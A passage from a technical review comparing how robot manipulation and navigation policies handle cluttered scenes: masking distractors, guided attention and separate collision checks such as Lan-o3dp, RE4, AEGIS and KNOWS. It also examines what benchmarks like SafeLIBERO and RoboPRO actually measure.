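The image stays intact, but training penalises every response to an unmarked object, whether to its colour or its position. This restriction is softer than a mask, because the policy can still respond to an unmarked glass if doing so reduces the imitation error by more than it adds in penalty. It is still closer to masking than to ObstaDiff, and the presence of the glass in the image is weak evidence that the policy uses it.

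Much therefore depends on which objects the model marks. Its prompt is better suited to obstacles than BYOVLA's, because it includes the demonstrator's action and instructs the model to identify the objects that mattered for that action. If the demonstrator swerved around a glass, the model could mark the glass because it helps explain the swerve. Gong and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who matters to a driver when on the road but not when on the pavement.

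The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 20 runs per condition. The average driving score rose from 47.8 with ordinary behaviour cloning to 62.4 on training routes, and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new routes. They also tested it on images with misleading icons that showed the previous braking and steering commands. Scores were lower with the icons, but the method still raised them from 32.8 to 44.7 on training routes and from 8.8 to 26.8 on new ones.

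Collisions lower these scores, but the scores don't show how many there were. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.50 for each pedestrian hit, 0.60 for each vehicle hit, 0.65 for each fixed object hit and 0.70 for each red light run. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60, the same as a car that breaks no rules but stops after 60 percent of the route. Gong and colleagues report only the combined score, so the improvement could come from fewer collisions, longer drives or both. The demonstrations came from *GABRIL* (2025), whose developers had picked the ten driving tasks for their potential to cause causal confusion.

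On a real WidowX arm, the method raised successes from 8 to 28 in 40 trials across two tasks, lifting a carrot and pulling a pot. With distractors in the background, successes rose from one to seven in ten trials with the carrot, and from none to six with the pot. The researchers counted only completed tasks, and these trials probably required little avoidance because the distractors were in the background.

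An earlier driving study, *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), provides the infraction data missing here. Porres and colleagues also trained a network's attention to match a map of important regions. Their map covered all nearby vehicles and pedestrians, along with signs, lane markings and road borders, so the network learned to attend to the likely obstacles. The infraction score is 1 for a drive without infractions and falls with each one. The training raised this score from 0.77 to 0.92 in one unfamiliar town. In a harder town, with more training data, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.70, while the share of completed routes barely changed. Two methods that supplied the maps as input instead scored 0.78 and 0.87 in the first town.

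The infraction score also covers red lights and stop signs, so not all of this gain comes from avoiding obstacles. Still, the gain suggests that guided attention can make driving safer if the guidance includes obstacles. A robot arm trained to attend only to the spoon and the towel would not get that benefit.

Deciding what to include is difficult when an object's importance changes. AutoFocus-IL queries the vision-language model again only when an object enters or leaves the scene. If the model judged a pedestrian on the pavement unimportant, that judgement still applies when the pedestrian steps into the road, because the set of objects is the same. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In this case, training would discourage the network from responding to the pedestrian when the response matters most.

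### Colouring the ground

In *Green for Go, Red for No*, Szvoren, Kanoulas and Tuptuk (2026) add information to the image used by a robot that navigates buildings. A segmentation network tints the floor green and everything else red, leaving the picture underneath visible. OmniVLA, a VLA for navigation, receives the tinted image and predicts seven points along the robot's path. In one version, they also add a sentence to the instruction to tell OmniVLA to stay in the green areas. They didn't retrain OmniVLA, so it had never learned what the colours meant.

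The researchers compared the predictions with the path a four-legged robot took in one recorded indoor episode. The average error at the farthest point fell from 0.22 metres to 0.16 with the tint, and to 0.15 with the extra sentence as well. But the predicted paths also shrank, from 0.63 metres to 0.45 and 0.43. A path that heads in a slightly wrong direction drifts further off course the longer it gets, so shortening it reduces the error without improving the direction. Dividing each error by the matching path length gives about 0.35 in all three cases.

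Szvoren and colleagues also conclude that the colours mainly shortened the predicted paths and did little for spatial reasoning. Shorter paths might make a robot more cautious, but the robot never drove along them, and the researchers did not measure collisions. They also left out the part of the recording where the robot climbed stairs, partly because the segmentation network tends to mark stairs as impassable.

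Similar information had a much larger effect when researchers trained a policy to act on it. *SAFER-Nav* (Ko, Lee and Nam, 2026) gave masks of free floor to a navigation policy through a new network branch and trained that branch on corrected paths. When an obstacle lay ahead, software shifted the demonstrated path towards the side with more free floor.

In a corridor with eight unfamiliar boxes, a small wheeled robot using both masks and corrected paths reached its goal in nine of ten trials and hit nothing in the successful runs. The original policy, which the method built on, reached the goal six times, with an average of 3.17 collisions per successful run. When Ko and colleagues removed the corrected paths but kept feeding the masks into the policy, the robot reached the goal in only three of ten trials. It began to turn when it met obstacles, but by inconsistent amounts and sometimes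 in the wrong direction. With the corrected paths but no direct connection from the masks to the main policy, it succeeded once. The collision averages exclude failed runs, most of which came from the policies without masks.

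## The case for a separate collision check on the unmasked scene

The policies in the last section had to learn from a single input both to ignore the fork's appearance and to respond to the glass's position. Other engineers divide these tasks between two components. The policy proposes a movement from an input that shows only the spoon, the towel and the gripper. A second component measures the whole scene, including the glass, and changes the movement if it would cause a collision.

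If M(o) is the masked image, â the movement that the policy proposes from it and F the check, the robot carries out

a = F(â, o).

Moving the glass from the left of the path to the right changes o but not â, so the check can bend the path one way in the first scene and the other way in the second.

The collision check has its own difficulties. It must distinguish allowed contacts from collisions, since the gripper is supposed to touch the spoon. It must also locate everything else using sensors and software that make mistakes. And because the glass is masked out of the policy's input, the policy will keep producing the same path through it, so the check has to supply the whole detour.

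Few research systems combine a masked policy with a separate collision check. Most check the output of a policy that still receives the whole scene. These systems show that engineers could add a check to a masked policy, but not how well the two would work together.

### Turning named obstacles into a cost

*Language-Guided Object-Centric Diffusion Policy for Generalizable and Collision-Aware Manipulation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest example of the pair. Its system, Lan-o3dp, gives a diffusion policy only the 3D points of the objects the task needs, such as the bowl and the pan in a pouring task. The researchers filtered the 40 demonstrations for each task the same way. Across 21 simulated tasks, this policy succeeded in 68.7 percent of trials, compared with 43.6 percent for a policy given the whole scene as 3D points and 39.3 percent for one given ordinary images.

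When the robot is in use, GPT-4 sorts the objects mentioned in the user's instruction into targets and obstacles. Segmentation software finds the 3D points of both. The target points go to the policy, and the obstacle points go into a cost function that steers the policy's output.

At each step in which the diffusion policy removes noise from its planned movement, Lan-o3dp adds a push:

Aₖ₋₁ = μₖ − ρ ∇C(Â₀) + σₖ z.

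Aₖ is the movement with k steps left, μₖ is what the policy alone would turn it into next, and σₖ z is a little new noise. Â₀ is the current guess at the finished movement. The cost C rises when a pose in that movement comes too close to the obstacle, ∇C is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and ρ sets how hard to push the other way. If the safety distance were 10 centimetres, a pose 4 centimetres to the right of the glass would be pushed to the right, and a pose 15 centimetres away would not be pushed.

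The guess Â₀ matters because the half-finished movement is too noisy for its distance from an obstacle to be very informative. Li, Feng and colleagues tested this by switching off the push at the last step. The robot then avoided no obstacles in the pouring task when the cost was computed from the noisy movement, but a cost computed from Â₀ worked as well as before.

In tests on a real arm, the researchers put bottles, a box, a kettle, a phone or a laptop in the way and ran five trials for each combination of task and obstacle. The robot hit the obstacle every time without the push, but avoided it in 23 of 35 trials with the push. In the pouring task it avoided the bottles in all five trials, the kettle in four and the box in three, but in the worst of the other combinations it avoided the obstacle only once. These figures measure avoidance, since a trial failed if the robot or the object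 in its grip hit the obstacle. The researchers don't report in how many of the 23 trials the robot also completed the task.

Lan-o3dp's biggest weakness is that it takes its obstacle list from the user's instruction. GPT-4 can find an obstacle in "Put the spoon on the towel and keep clear of the glass", but not in "Put the spoon on the towel". If GPT-4 returns no obstacles, the cost is zero everywhere and the robot moves as it did in the trials without the push. The user then has to notice every hazard, which the unmasked scene was supposed to make unnecessary.

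Two simplifications also limit the detours. Before each short stretch of motion, the software picks the single obstacle point nearest to the gripper and measures every pose against that point, so a second bottle further along has no effect until the gripper is closer to it than to the first. In the real trials, the software also measured only horizontal distance, so it could steer the gripper around a low obstacle but never over it.

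### Finding obstacles that nobody named

*RE4* finds obstacles by subtracting the target, the robot, the table surface and the permanent workspace from the depth image, so nobody has to name the glass.

RE4 works much like a mask, though it doesn't edit the image its policy receives. It estimates the target's position and orientation, finds the recorded demonstration that best matches them, shifts that demonstration to fit the target's new position and replays it. Other objects can affect the match only by making that estimate less accurate. With three distractors in a simulated scene, the version built on a strong pose estimator still moved a can correctly in 96 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent for an ordinary diffusion policy. A collision check decides which of the matching demonstrations are safe to replay, so RE4 matches on the target alone but still checks for collisions with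 everything else.

To test the check, the researchers fixed a post in the workspace at a height where 98 of the 200 demonstrations would have carried the can into it. Without the workspace scan, the software also counted the walls of the bin as obstacles. Since every demonstration ends inside a bin, it rejected all 200, including the 102 in which the can would have missed the post.

With the scan, the check rejected 93 of the 98 dangerous demonstrations (94.9 percent) and 20 of the 102 safe ones, so 82.3 percent of its rejections were correct. The robot still had 87 demonstrations to choose from, five of which would have hit the post. The researchers preferred false alarms to misses because a false alarm removes only one of about a hundred candidates, while a miss sends the can into the post.

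Getting to those figures took several corrections, which give an idea of how much can go wrong between a depth camera and a usable obstacle map:

- When the software removed only a sphere around the gripper, the robot's own forearm stayed in the map as a phantom obstacle and ruled out every candidate.
- When it rebuilt the map during the movement, the arm hid the post from the camera at the moments that mattered. The share of bad demonstrations it caught fell to 56.8 percent, so the researchers built the map once, from the first frame.
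- A test on the gripper's path gave wrong answers, because the can hangs below the gripper and follows a slightly different path. The final check sweeps the can's shape through the scene.

A map from the first frame can't include a cup that arrives later. The check runs only while the robot is carrying something, so it doesn't protect a glass between the empty gripper and the can. If the check rejects every candidate, *RE4* replays the best match anyway so the robot always has something to do. With the check on, the robot succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials with the post, and it did far worse with the check off. The test suited the method because about half of the recorded routes already cleared the post. A taller post would have blocked more of them, and *RE4* can't create new routes.

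### Correcting a finished movement

A check can also leave the policy's internals alone and alter only its final command. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, did this for π0.5, and their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the single object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. Grounding DINO finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply its 3D points.
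3. Software wraps the points in the smallest ellipsoid that contains them and puts another ellipsoid around the gripper.
4. At each moment, a small optimisation finds the command closest to the policy's own that keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

The fourth step uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and reaches zero at the point of collision. Here it is the gap between the ellipsoids. If u is the command and u_VLA the policy's choice, the robot solves

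minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The condition limits how fast the gripper may approach the obstacle, and the limit gets stricter as the gap closes. Suppose α(h) is 2h per second. At a gap of 10 centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to 20 centimetres a second. At 1 centimetre the limit is 2 centimetres a second, and at zero the gripper may not get any closer. If a policy approaches at 15 centimetres a second, the condition doesn't slow it until the gap falls below 7.5 centimetres.

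Hu and colleagues prove that under this rule the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the vision-language model picked the right object and that the ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee depends entirely on correct perception. The proof also covers only one obstacle and one part of the robot. If two glasses stand beside the path, the second has no ellipsoid, and the forearm can knock either off the table.

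Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO to measure the effect, using 16 tasks from LIBERO, the simulated task set on which Lou and colleagues tested their world model. Objects in LIBERO rarely get in the arm's way, so SafeLIBERO adds an obstacle to each task. Each task has two versions, with the obstacle either close to the target (Level I) or across the arm's path (Level II), which makes 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the same episode can count as both a success and a collision. Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50 percent and task success by nearly 10 percent. Success can rise along with safety because an arm that hits a milk carton often fails to finish the task.

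AEGIS has no mask, so π0.5 received the full image, including the obstacle. None of the four steps depends on this, so the same filter could also work on a masked policy's actions if the vision-language model and the depth cameras kept the unedited view. AEGIS's prompt is at least the right kind, since it is meant to identify the object that might obstruct the robot, whereas BYOVLA's is meant to identify what the task doesn't need.

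### Reading the target from the policy's attention

Querying a vision-language model is slow, so a filter like AEGIS does it once, at the start. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster signal inside the policy. A VLA built on a transformer contains many attention heads, which each weigh the parts of the image differently. In π0.5, one head reliably gives most weight to the object the gripper is about to approach.

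Their filter, KNOWS, adds up that head's attention over recent frames and divides it by each object's size in the image, so that a large object doesn't score higher just because it fills more of the picture. The filter treats the object with the highest score as the target and every other tracked object as an obstacle. If the top two scores are too close, it treats everything as an obstacle until the target becomes clear. If it finds no safe command, the arm stops. The whole check takes 49 milliseconds, fast enough to run 20 times a second and follow moving objects.

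Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle slides into the robot's path during the episode. They compared KNOWS with π0.5 alone and with π0.5 plus a filter that imitates AEGIS by fixing one obstacle ellipsoid at the start. The imitation got the obstacle's true outline from the simulator, so it had more accurate information about the obstacle than the real AEGIS would. The table shows their results averaged over the benchmark's four task groups.

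| Obstacle | Measure | No filter | Obstacle fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target (I) | Collision rate | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| | Collision-free success | 11.5% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| Across the path (II) | Collision rate | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
| | Collision-free success | 20.0% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving (III) | Collision rate | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| | Collision-free success | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

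Both filters multiplied the collision-free success rate when the obstacle stood still, but only KNOWS did so when it moved. Without a filter, π0.5 hit something in about four out of five episodes even though every obstacle was in view, so it showed little avoidance behavior that a mask could remove.

With KNOWS, the robot still collided in roughly a quarter of episodes. KNOWS protects only the gripper, and Park and colleagues report occasional hits with the elbow and upper arm. Noisy depth readings can also make an ellipsoid too small. Park and colleagues describe their version of h as a practical safety margin and don't claim a formal guarantee.

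KNOWS doesn't use a mask either, but a system that does already has most of what this filter needs. The chosen set lists the objects the robot may touch, and everything else can go on the obstacle list. The attention signal is more specific, because it shifts from the spoon to the towel as the task proceeds. Park and colleagues didn't test whether the attention head that produces this signal still works when the policy receives an edited image.

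### Safe but unfinished

A robot can avoid every collision by never moving, or it can pursue its task without regard for collisions. Most collision checks produce behavior between these extremes. *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) shows where AEGIS and three systems that avoid obstacles in different ways fall in that range.

*CAPE* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further than masking. Its policy learns from movements in empty scenes and receives no image, only the recent poses of the gripper and the start and goal of the movement. Obstacles enter only through a separate cost, as 3D points, much as in Lan-o3dp. The robot carries out the first part of a plan, adds some noise to the rest, refines it again under the cost and repeats. Each round starts from a path that already bends a little around the obstacle, so a weaker push from the cost is enough.

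*DemoGen* (2025) trains a policy to see obstacles and avoid them itself, without a mask or a separate collision check. It adds artificial boxes and cones to the 3D points of recorded demonstrations, uses a motion planner to find a path around each one, and trains the policy on the results. On a real robot carrying a teddy bear past everyday objects, the policy avoided the objects in 22 of 25 trials. A policy trained on the original demonstrations might knock over a coffee cup in the same situation.

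DetAug also changes the demonstrations but adds no obstacles to them. It replaces the free movements in each demonstration, before the grasp and between grasp and release, with random arcs, and leaves the grasp and release unchanged. Each arc is labeled with two numbers for how far it bends and in which direction. The policy learns to produce the detour a label specifies, but not when a detour is needed. When the robot is working, software draws 32 new random labels at every replanning step, has the policy generate a movement for each, tests them all against the obstacle's shape and runs the one with the least collision.

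O'Mahoney and colleagues ran all four on SafeLIBERO.

| System | Collision-free success | Task success | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetAug | 52.2% | 67.6% | 65.4% |
| CAPE | 30.6% | 36.0% | 74.7% |
| AEGIS | 26.6% | 35.9% | 64.2% |
| DemoGen | 20.3% | 54.9% | 26.3% |

Subtracting the first column from the other two splits the episodes into four outcomes.

| System | Finished, no collision | Finished, collision | Unfinished, no collision | Unfinished, collision |
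|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetAug | 52.2% | 15.4% | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| CAPE | 30.6% | 5.4% | 44.1% | 19.9% |
| AEGIS | 26.6% | 9.3% | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| DemoGen | 20.3% | 34.6% | 6.0% | 39.1% |

CAPE avoided the most collisions, but in 44 percent of episodes it neither hit anything nor finished the task. On the long tasks, it avoided collisions 79.0 percent of the time but finished only 3.0 percent of the tasks. O'Mahoney and colleagues explain that these episodes often ended when time ran out because the policy could not find a way past the obstacle. DemoGen finished more than half of its tasks, but it hit something during most of those. O'Mahoney and colleagues attribute the collisions to the way its policy receives the obstacle's shape, as a single compressed summary that was too weak to move the path far.

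A robot can get stuck under the barrier rule. If the policy steers straight at the glass, the rule replaces its command with the closest allowed one, which is the same movement without the part that approaches the glass. In a head-on approach, that leaves almost no movement, so the arm slows down and stops in front of the glass. At the next step, the policy steers straight at the glass again. A masked policy is especially prone to this because its image doesn't show the glass or any other reason to change route.

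Stronger guidance doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues plotted paths from one real planning task at three guidance strengths, without CAPE's repeated refinement. The weakest guidance left the path too close to the obstacles. The middle strength pulled neighbouring points to opposite sides of the central obstacle, so the path broke up and still hit it. The strongest bent the path too sharply for the robot to follow. They criticise Lan-o3dp on the same grounds, because its cost function rewards distance from the obstacle but doesn't account for finishing the task.

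DetAug has an advantage because its policy can already make wide detours, so the check only has to choose one. When O'Mahoney and colleagues instead steered the same policy with the gradient of the same collision cost, collision-free success on one group of tasks fell by 26 percentage points. They penalised only overlap with the obstacle, because rewarding extra distance from it led to needlessly roundabout paths and frequent task failures.

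The comparison offers limited evidence about cameras and masks. All four systems got object positions straight from the simulator, so none had to find the glass in an image. DetAug's policy could not account for obstacles because it never learned from them, but it had no image to mask. The researchers also left out about 20 percent of the tasks because none of the recorded grasps or releases could clear the obstacle. Every method scored close to zero on those tasks, so the published rates are higher than they would be on the full benchmark.

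The underlying policy probably matters as much as the filter. AEGIS finished 26.6 percent of episodes cleanly in this test, where it corrected a small policy that had no vision. In Park and colleagues' tests, the imitation of AEGIS corrected π0.5 and had the obstacle's true outline, and it finished about 59 percent cleanly across Levels I and II. A check can also improve safety without sacrificing task completion. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints while a VLA is generating its movement, instead of correcting one finished action at a time. On SafeLIBERO it avoided collisions in 82.81 percent of episodes and completed the task in 81.62 percent. Those two rates imply a collision-free success rate between 64.4 and 81.6 percent, and even the lower figure is well above DetAug's.

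On a real arm, with ten trials for each of four kinds of obstacle, DetAug succeeded in 87.5 percent of trials, DemoGen in 80, CAPE in 35 and AEGIS in 30. CAPE and AEGIS again had trouble with large detours, and their corrections also disturbed the grasp, which DetAug doesn't alter. DetAug and DemoGen differ by only three trials out of 40, which is too small a gap to show that a blind policy with a collision check works better than a policy trained to see obstacles.

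### Bending the whole path

*Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) attributes many unfinished trials to how the push acts on the path. Lan-o3dp corrects each pose separately. If only the fourth pose is too close to the glass, only that pose moves, and the path gets a kink instead of curving around the glass.

Their policy outputs a series of small displacements, so each position is the sum of all the displacements before it. If hᵢ is the gradient of the obstacle cost at position i, the correction to displacement j is

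gⱼ = −(hⱼ + hⱼ₊₁ + … + h_H),

where H is the last position in the plan. A problem at the fourth position now changes the first four displacements equally. If each shifts 1 centimetre to the left, the four positions move by 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres, and the arm starts to turn well before it reaches the glass.

With this guidance, the policy succeeded without a collision in 54 of 80 trials across four arrangements of obstacles on a real table. The same policy had no collision-free successes without guidance, although it had completed all 20 trials on a clear table. Successes fell as the free space shrank, from 18 of 20 trials with one rectangular obstacle to 8 of 20 with four obstacles.

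Guidance in the style of Lan-o3dp succeeded only 4 times out of 80. This isn't a fair test of Lan-o3dp as a whole, because Wang, Xia and colleagues copied the way it pushes the robot away from obstacles but didn't copy its mask. Their policies received 3D points from the whole tabletop, including obstacles that had never appeared in training, which may have confused the policy as well as blocked the robot. The study shows how to build a better check, but nobody has yet tried that check with a masked policy. The check didn't use perception either, since the researchers measured each obstacle by hand and tuned the strength of the push for every arrangement.

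*FOCI POLICY* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs a masked policy with a conventional motion planner that routes the robot around other objects. The policy receives only the 3D points of the two objects that have to meet, such as a bottle and a rack, and predicts how one should move relative to the other just before they meet. The planner then finds a collision-free path to the start of that movement. This arrangement suits a masked policy well because the policy never proposes a route through the clutter. However, the robot follows the predicted final movement without a separate check for collisions with objects beside the rack. With one demonstration per task, the system succeeded in 53 to 80 percent of trials on five real tasks. Fu and colleagues counted completed tasks but not collisions, so how well the planner protected other objects is unknown.

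### Moving the objects first

All these checks leave the glass where it is, whereas StageCraft, by Pangaonkar and colleagues, has the robot put troublesome objects in a bin first. It uses no mask, and its only check comes before the policy starts. In tests on a real arm with one to five added objects, it raised success rates by an average of 40 percentage points, bringing both VLAs close to their rates on a clear table. The vision-language model had been given ten earlier trials to work from.

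If someone asks a robot to put a spoon on a towel and then finds the wine glass in a bin, the robot has caused a side effect, even though nothing hit the glass. StageCraft is designed to remove as few objects as possible, but it counts them all equally. The objects in its tests included a cloth and a plush toy, which can be dropped without damage. Dropping a full glass or a lit candle can do harm, so removing one could be worse than the collision it prevents.

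The rule for unfamiliar objects strengthens this concern. Because StageCraft judges objects by the earlier trials, it automatically removes anything that never appeared in them. Pangaonkar and colleagues regard this as the cautious choice. It is cautious for the policy's success rate but not for the objects, because the robot most readily picks up the ones it knows least about. It removes them using pre-programmed movements through the same clutter, and the researchers didn't count what those movements hit.

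Clearing the table is harmless when its owner would have done the same. A robot could make harm less likely by asking first, setting objects on a shelf instead of dropping them, and putting them back afterwards. StageCraft's procedure includes none of these steps, and adding them would not raise a success score.

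## What the evidence says about confusion, obstruction and lost avoidance

Masking removes most of the harm from clutter if the clutter mainly misleads the robot, but it does little good and may make things worse if the clutter mainly gets in the arm's way. Two benchmarks from late 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about which is the main problem.

### Confusion or obstruction

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose policies in simulated homes without training them on the benchmark's scenes. In one task, the robot had to lift an object with others crowded around it. The best of five policies succeeded in 18.0 percent of trials. Every policy's success rate fell by more than half when five or more objects stood close to the target.

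The researchers then watched about 200 trials from each of three policies and labelled the outcomes. Approaching or grasping the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop in success between sparse and crowded scenes. The robot approached or grasped the wrong object in 157 of the 611 labelled trials, and it failed because it hit clutter on the way to the right object in only 26.

In RoboPRO, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that clutter lowered success far more than changes of appearance did. They fine-tuned three VLAs (π0, π0.5 and X-VLA) on the benchmark's 16,000 demonstrations and tested them on 80 household tasks. Adding 6 to 15 obstacles lowered success rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. On 12 of the tasks, they also changed the lighting, blurred or shifted the camera image, gave surfaces new textures, added unfamiliar objects and reworded the instructions. These changes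 lowered each policy's success rate by an average of 2 points. Rewording had the largest effect, at 6 to 8 points. Unfamiliar objects and textures had almost no effect, which suggests that the obstacles did not lower success mainly by looking strange.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies label trials. Guru and colleagues' "wrong object" category includes trials where the gripper merely touches something other than the target. Their "clutter collision" category applies only if the robot attempts the correct object and fails because of the collision. Li and colleagues count any clear displacement of a non-target object as a collision, whatever the robot was trying to do. The table applies both sets of rules to the spoon task.

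| What happens | Label in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense | Label in RoboPRO |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picks up the fork instead of the spoon | Wrong object | Failure with collision |
| The gripper knocks over the glass and never reaches the spoon | Wrong object | Failure with collision |
| The gripper reaches the spoon but fails because it hit the glass | Clutter collision | Failure with collision |
| The gripper knocks over the glass, and the robot completes the task | Success | Success with collision |

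An accidental knock can therefore count as confusion in one benchmark, and a mistaken grasp can count as a collision in the other. People labelled the trials for Guru and colleagues and may have recognised some knocks as accidental, so the true split between confusion and collision is uncertain. Their collision category also excludes every trial in which the robot hit something but still lifted the target.

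Object placement widens the gap. Guru and colleagues moved objects into a ring around the target, where they compete with it for the policy's attention. They kept only the scenes in which a simple planner could lift the target, even though it had no collision avoidance and could knock things over. This filter guarantees that the task is possible, but it also removes scenes in which clutter would have stopped a robot that ignores obstacles. Li and colleagues did nearly the opposite by putting their obstacles in the swept volume.

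The policies also differed in their training. Half of the RoboPRO demonstrations took place in clutter, so the fine-tuned policies had plenty of practice telling targets from other objects. Guru and colleagues used policies fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. Only about 17 percent of the 396 DROID episodes they sampled had four or more objects close to the target. Such practice can remove a lot of confusion. When Chavan and colleagues pasted pictures of competing objects into their tidy demonstrations, success in simulation with actual competing objects present rose from 39.5 to 100 percent with a fixed container and from 14.0 to 64.0 percent with a movable one. The failures that remain after such training are more likely to come from obstruction.

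RoboPRO's published rates can be used to calculate how often episodes succeeded or failed with a collision. Subtracting the collision-free success rate from the success rate gives the share of episodes that succeeded with a collision. Subtracting that share from the collision rate gives the share that failed with one.

| Policy | Failed with a collision, clean scenes | Failed with a collision, clutter | Failed without a collision, clean scenes | Failed without a collision, clutter |
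|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 6% | 27% | 44% | 33% |
| π0 | 11% | 31% | 29% | 22% |
| π0.5 | 8% | 19% | 22% | 20% |

Clutter made failures with a collision two to five times as common, while failures without one became rarer. That fits obstruction but doesn't rule out confusion, since a robot that grabs the wrong bottle also moves it by more than a centimetre. The table also shows that objects moved in most of the added failures, so these were rarely harmless hesitation.

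Other experiments isolate confusion better because they vary only resemblance. Chavan and colleagues had already shown that objects of the target's colour severely impair a policy's choice of what to pick up. Containers of the right shape did the same to its choice of where to put the object. With two such containers in view, the policy still picked up the right object in 97.5 percent of trials but then placed it correctly in only 33.9 percent. In a separate test with cups, they gave a modified policy a small picture of the object to fetch. When they swapped in a picture of a distractor, the share of trials in which the robot took that distractor rose from at most 1 percent to between 35 and 91 percent. The picture contained no information about position, so it redirected the arm only by changing what the policy looked for.

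The paper that introduced CGVD, *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It compared distractors that resembled the target with arbitrary objects, and found that failures were concentrated among the look-alikes. Obstruction can't easily explain that pattern, because an arbitrary object is just as solid as a look-alike. On the carrot task, moderate clutter even slightly improved the performance of the unmasked policies. The researchers suspect that these scenes looked more like the policies' training images than a bare table did.

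In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli and colleagues placed 1 to 12 objects at random in each simulated scene but kept a gap around the target, a layout that allows both kinds of harm. The mixture differed by policy. CogACT, a VLA, usually reached the correct object but then often failed to grasp it. π0 grasped better, but when it failed to reach the target, its gripper sometimes never came within half a metre of it, which the researchers took as a sign that π0 was heading for something else. The share of harm due to confusion therefore depends on the policy as well as the scene, and neither benchmark's headline figure would apply to a new robot in a new kitchen.

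### How much avoidance there is to lose

Masking can reduce a policy's obstacle avoidance only if the policy already avoids obstacles to some extent. RoboPRO provides the most useful figures, because its scoring ignores light touches. The three policies moved a non-target object in 3 percent of episodes in clean scenes, but in cluttered scenes π0.5 did so in 27 percent, X-VLA in 35 percent and π0 in 37 percent. Collisions with fixed furniture stayed about the same, so the added contacts were with the obstacles. π0.5 completed 61 percent of the cluttered tasks, but only 48 percent without a collision.

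Despite these rates, the placement rule suggests that the policies do respond to obstacles. A robot that simply repeated a successful demonstration would have displaced something in most episodes. π0.5 finished nearly half of the episodes without displacing anything, which suggests that it often changed its route. Part of the result could be luck, because its movements vary anyway and it might pass above a stapler or graze a bottle without shifting it far enough to count.

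The effect of crowding also hints at some avoidance. If each object on the table had the same independent chance of causing a collision, and six objects produced one in about 30 percent of episodes, fifteen would produce one in about 59 percent. The measured rate for π0.5 rose only to 37 percent at fifteen objects, with most of the increase already present at six. A policy that steers around objects would produce a flat curve like this, but so would a set of tasks in which some layouts almost always cause collisions and the others almost never do.

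A more direct test is to change what the demonstrations teach. Li and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on four selections from their data and compared the results on 12 tasks. A motion planner that avoids collisions produced every demonstration, but the clean scenes had no added obstacles for it to avoid.

| Demonstrations used | Success, clean scenes | Success, clutter | Collision-free success, clutter | Share of cluttered successes without a collision |
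|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 clean | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% | 66% |
| 8,000 cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% | 69% |
| 4,000 of each | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% | 72% |
| All 16,000 | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% | 66% |

Fine-tuning only on cluttered scenes more than doubled collision-free success in clutter, from 15.8 to 38.3 percent, but lowered it by a few points in clean scenes. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the planner's detours, since a policy trained only on clutter does not have to fit both those detours and the direct movements used on a clean table.

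The last column, which is calculated from the two before it, complicates that explanation. Whichever data the policy learned from, about two thirds of its successes in clutter were free of collisions. That share should have risen if the cluttered demonstrations had mainly taught avoidance. They may instead have helped the policy recognise its target, which would produce more successes both with and without collisions. The original explanation could still hold if the policy trained on clean scenes succeeded only in layouts where little was in the way, because it could then avoid collisions without any skill at avoidance. Collision rates for the four versions would help to settle this, but Li and colleagues don't give them.

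Policies trained on little avoidance do worse. π0 has a 47 percent success rate in three tests, which makes the other columns easy to compare.

| Test of π0 | Added objects | What counts as a collision | Success | Collision rate | Collision-free success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distracted Robot*, simulation | 1 to 12, at random | Any contact with a distractor | 47% | 84% | 9% |
| *Distracted Robot*, real arm | 0 to 16 | Any contact with a distractor | 47% | 38% | 33% |
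| Li and colleagues, simulation | 6 to 15, in the swept volume | Displacement or sustained force | 47% | 45% | 33% |

The version in the last row had trained on thousands of cluttered demonstrations and faced obstacles in its path, but its scoring allowed light touches. The real arm in the second row had more room than the simulated one, and a sixth of its trials had no distractors. Because of these differences, the figures can't be used to rank the three versions by caution. They do show that success rate is a poor guide to collisions, since a 47 percent success rate came with a collision-free rate of 9 percent in one case and 33 percent in another.

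SpatialVLA, a policy designed for better spatial understanding, was a partial exception in *Distracted Robot*. It touched distractors in 68 percent of simulated scenes, compared with 84 percent for π0 and 87 percent for CogACT. It completed only 24 percent of the tasks, but about a third of those completions involved no contact, compared with a fifth for the other two. SpatialVLA would probably lose more avoidance from masking than π0 would, despite its lower success rate.

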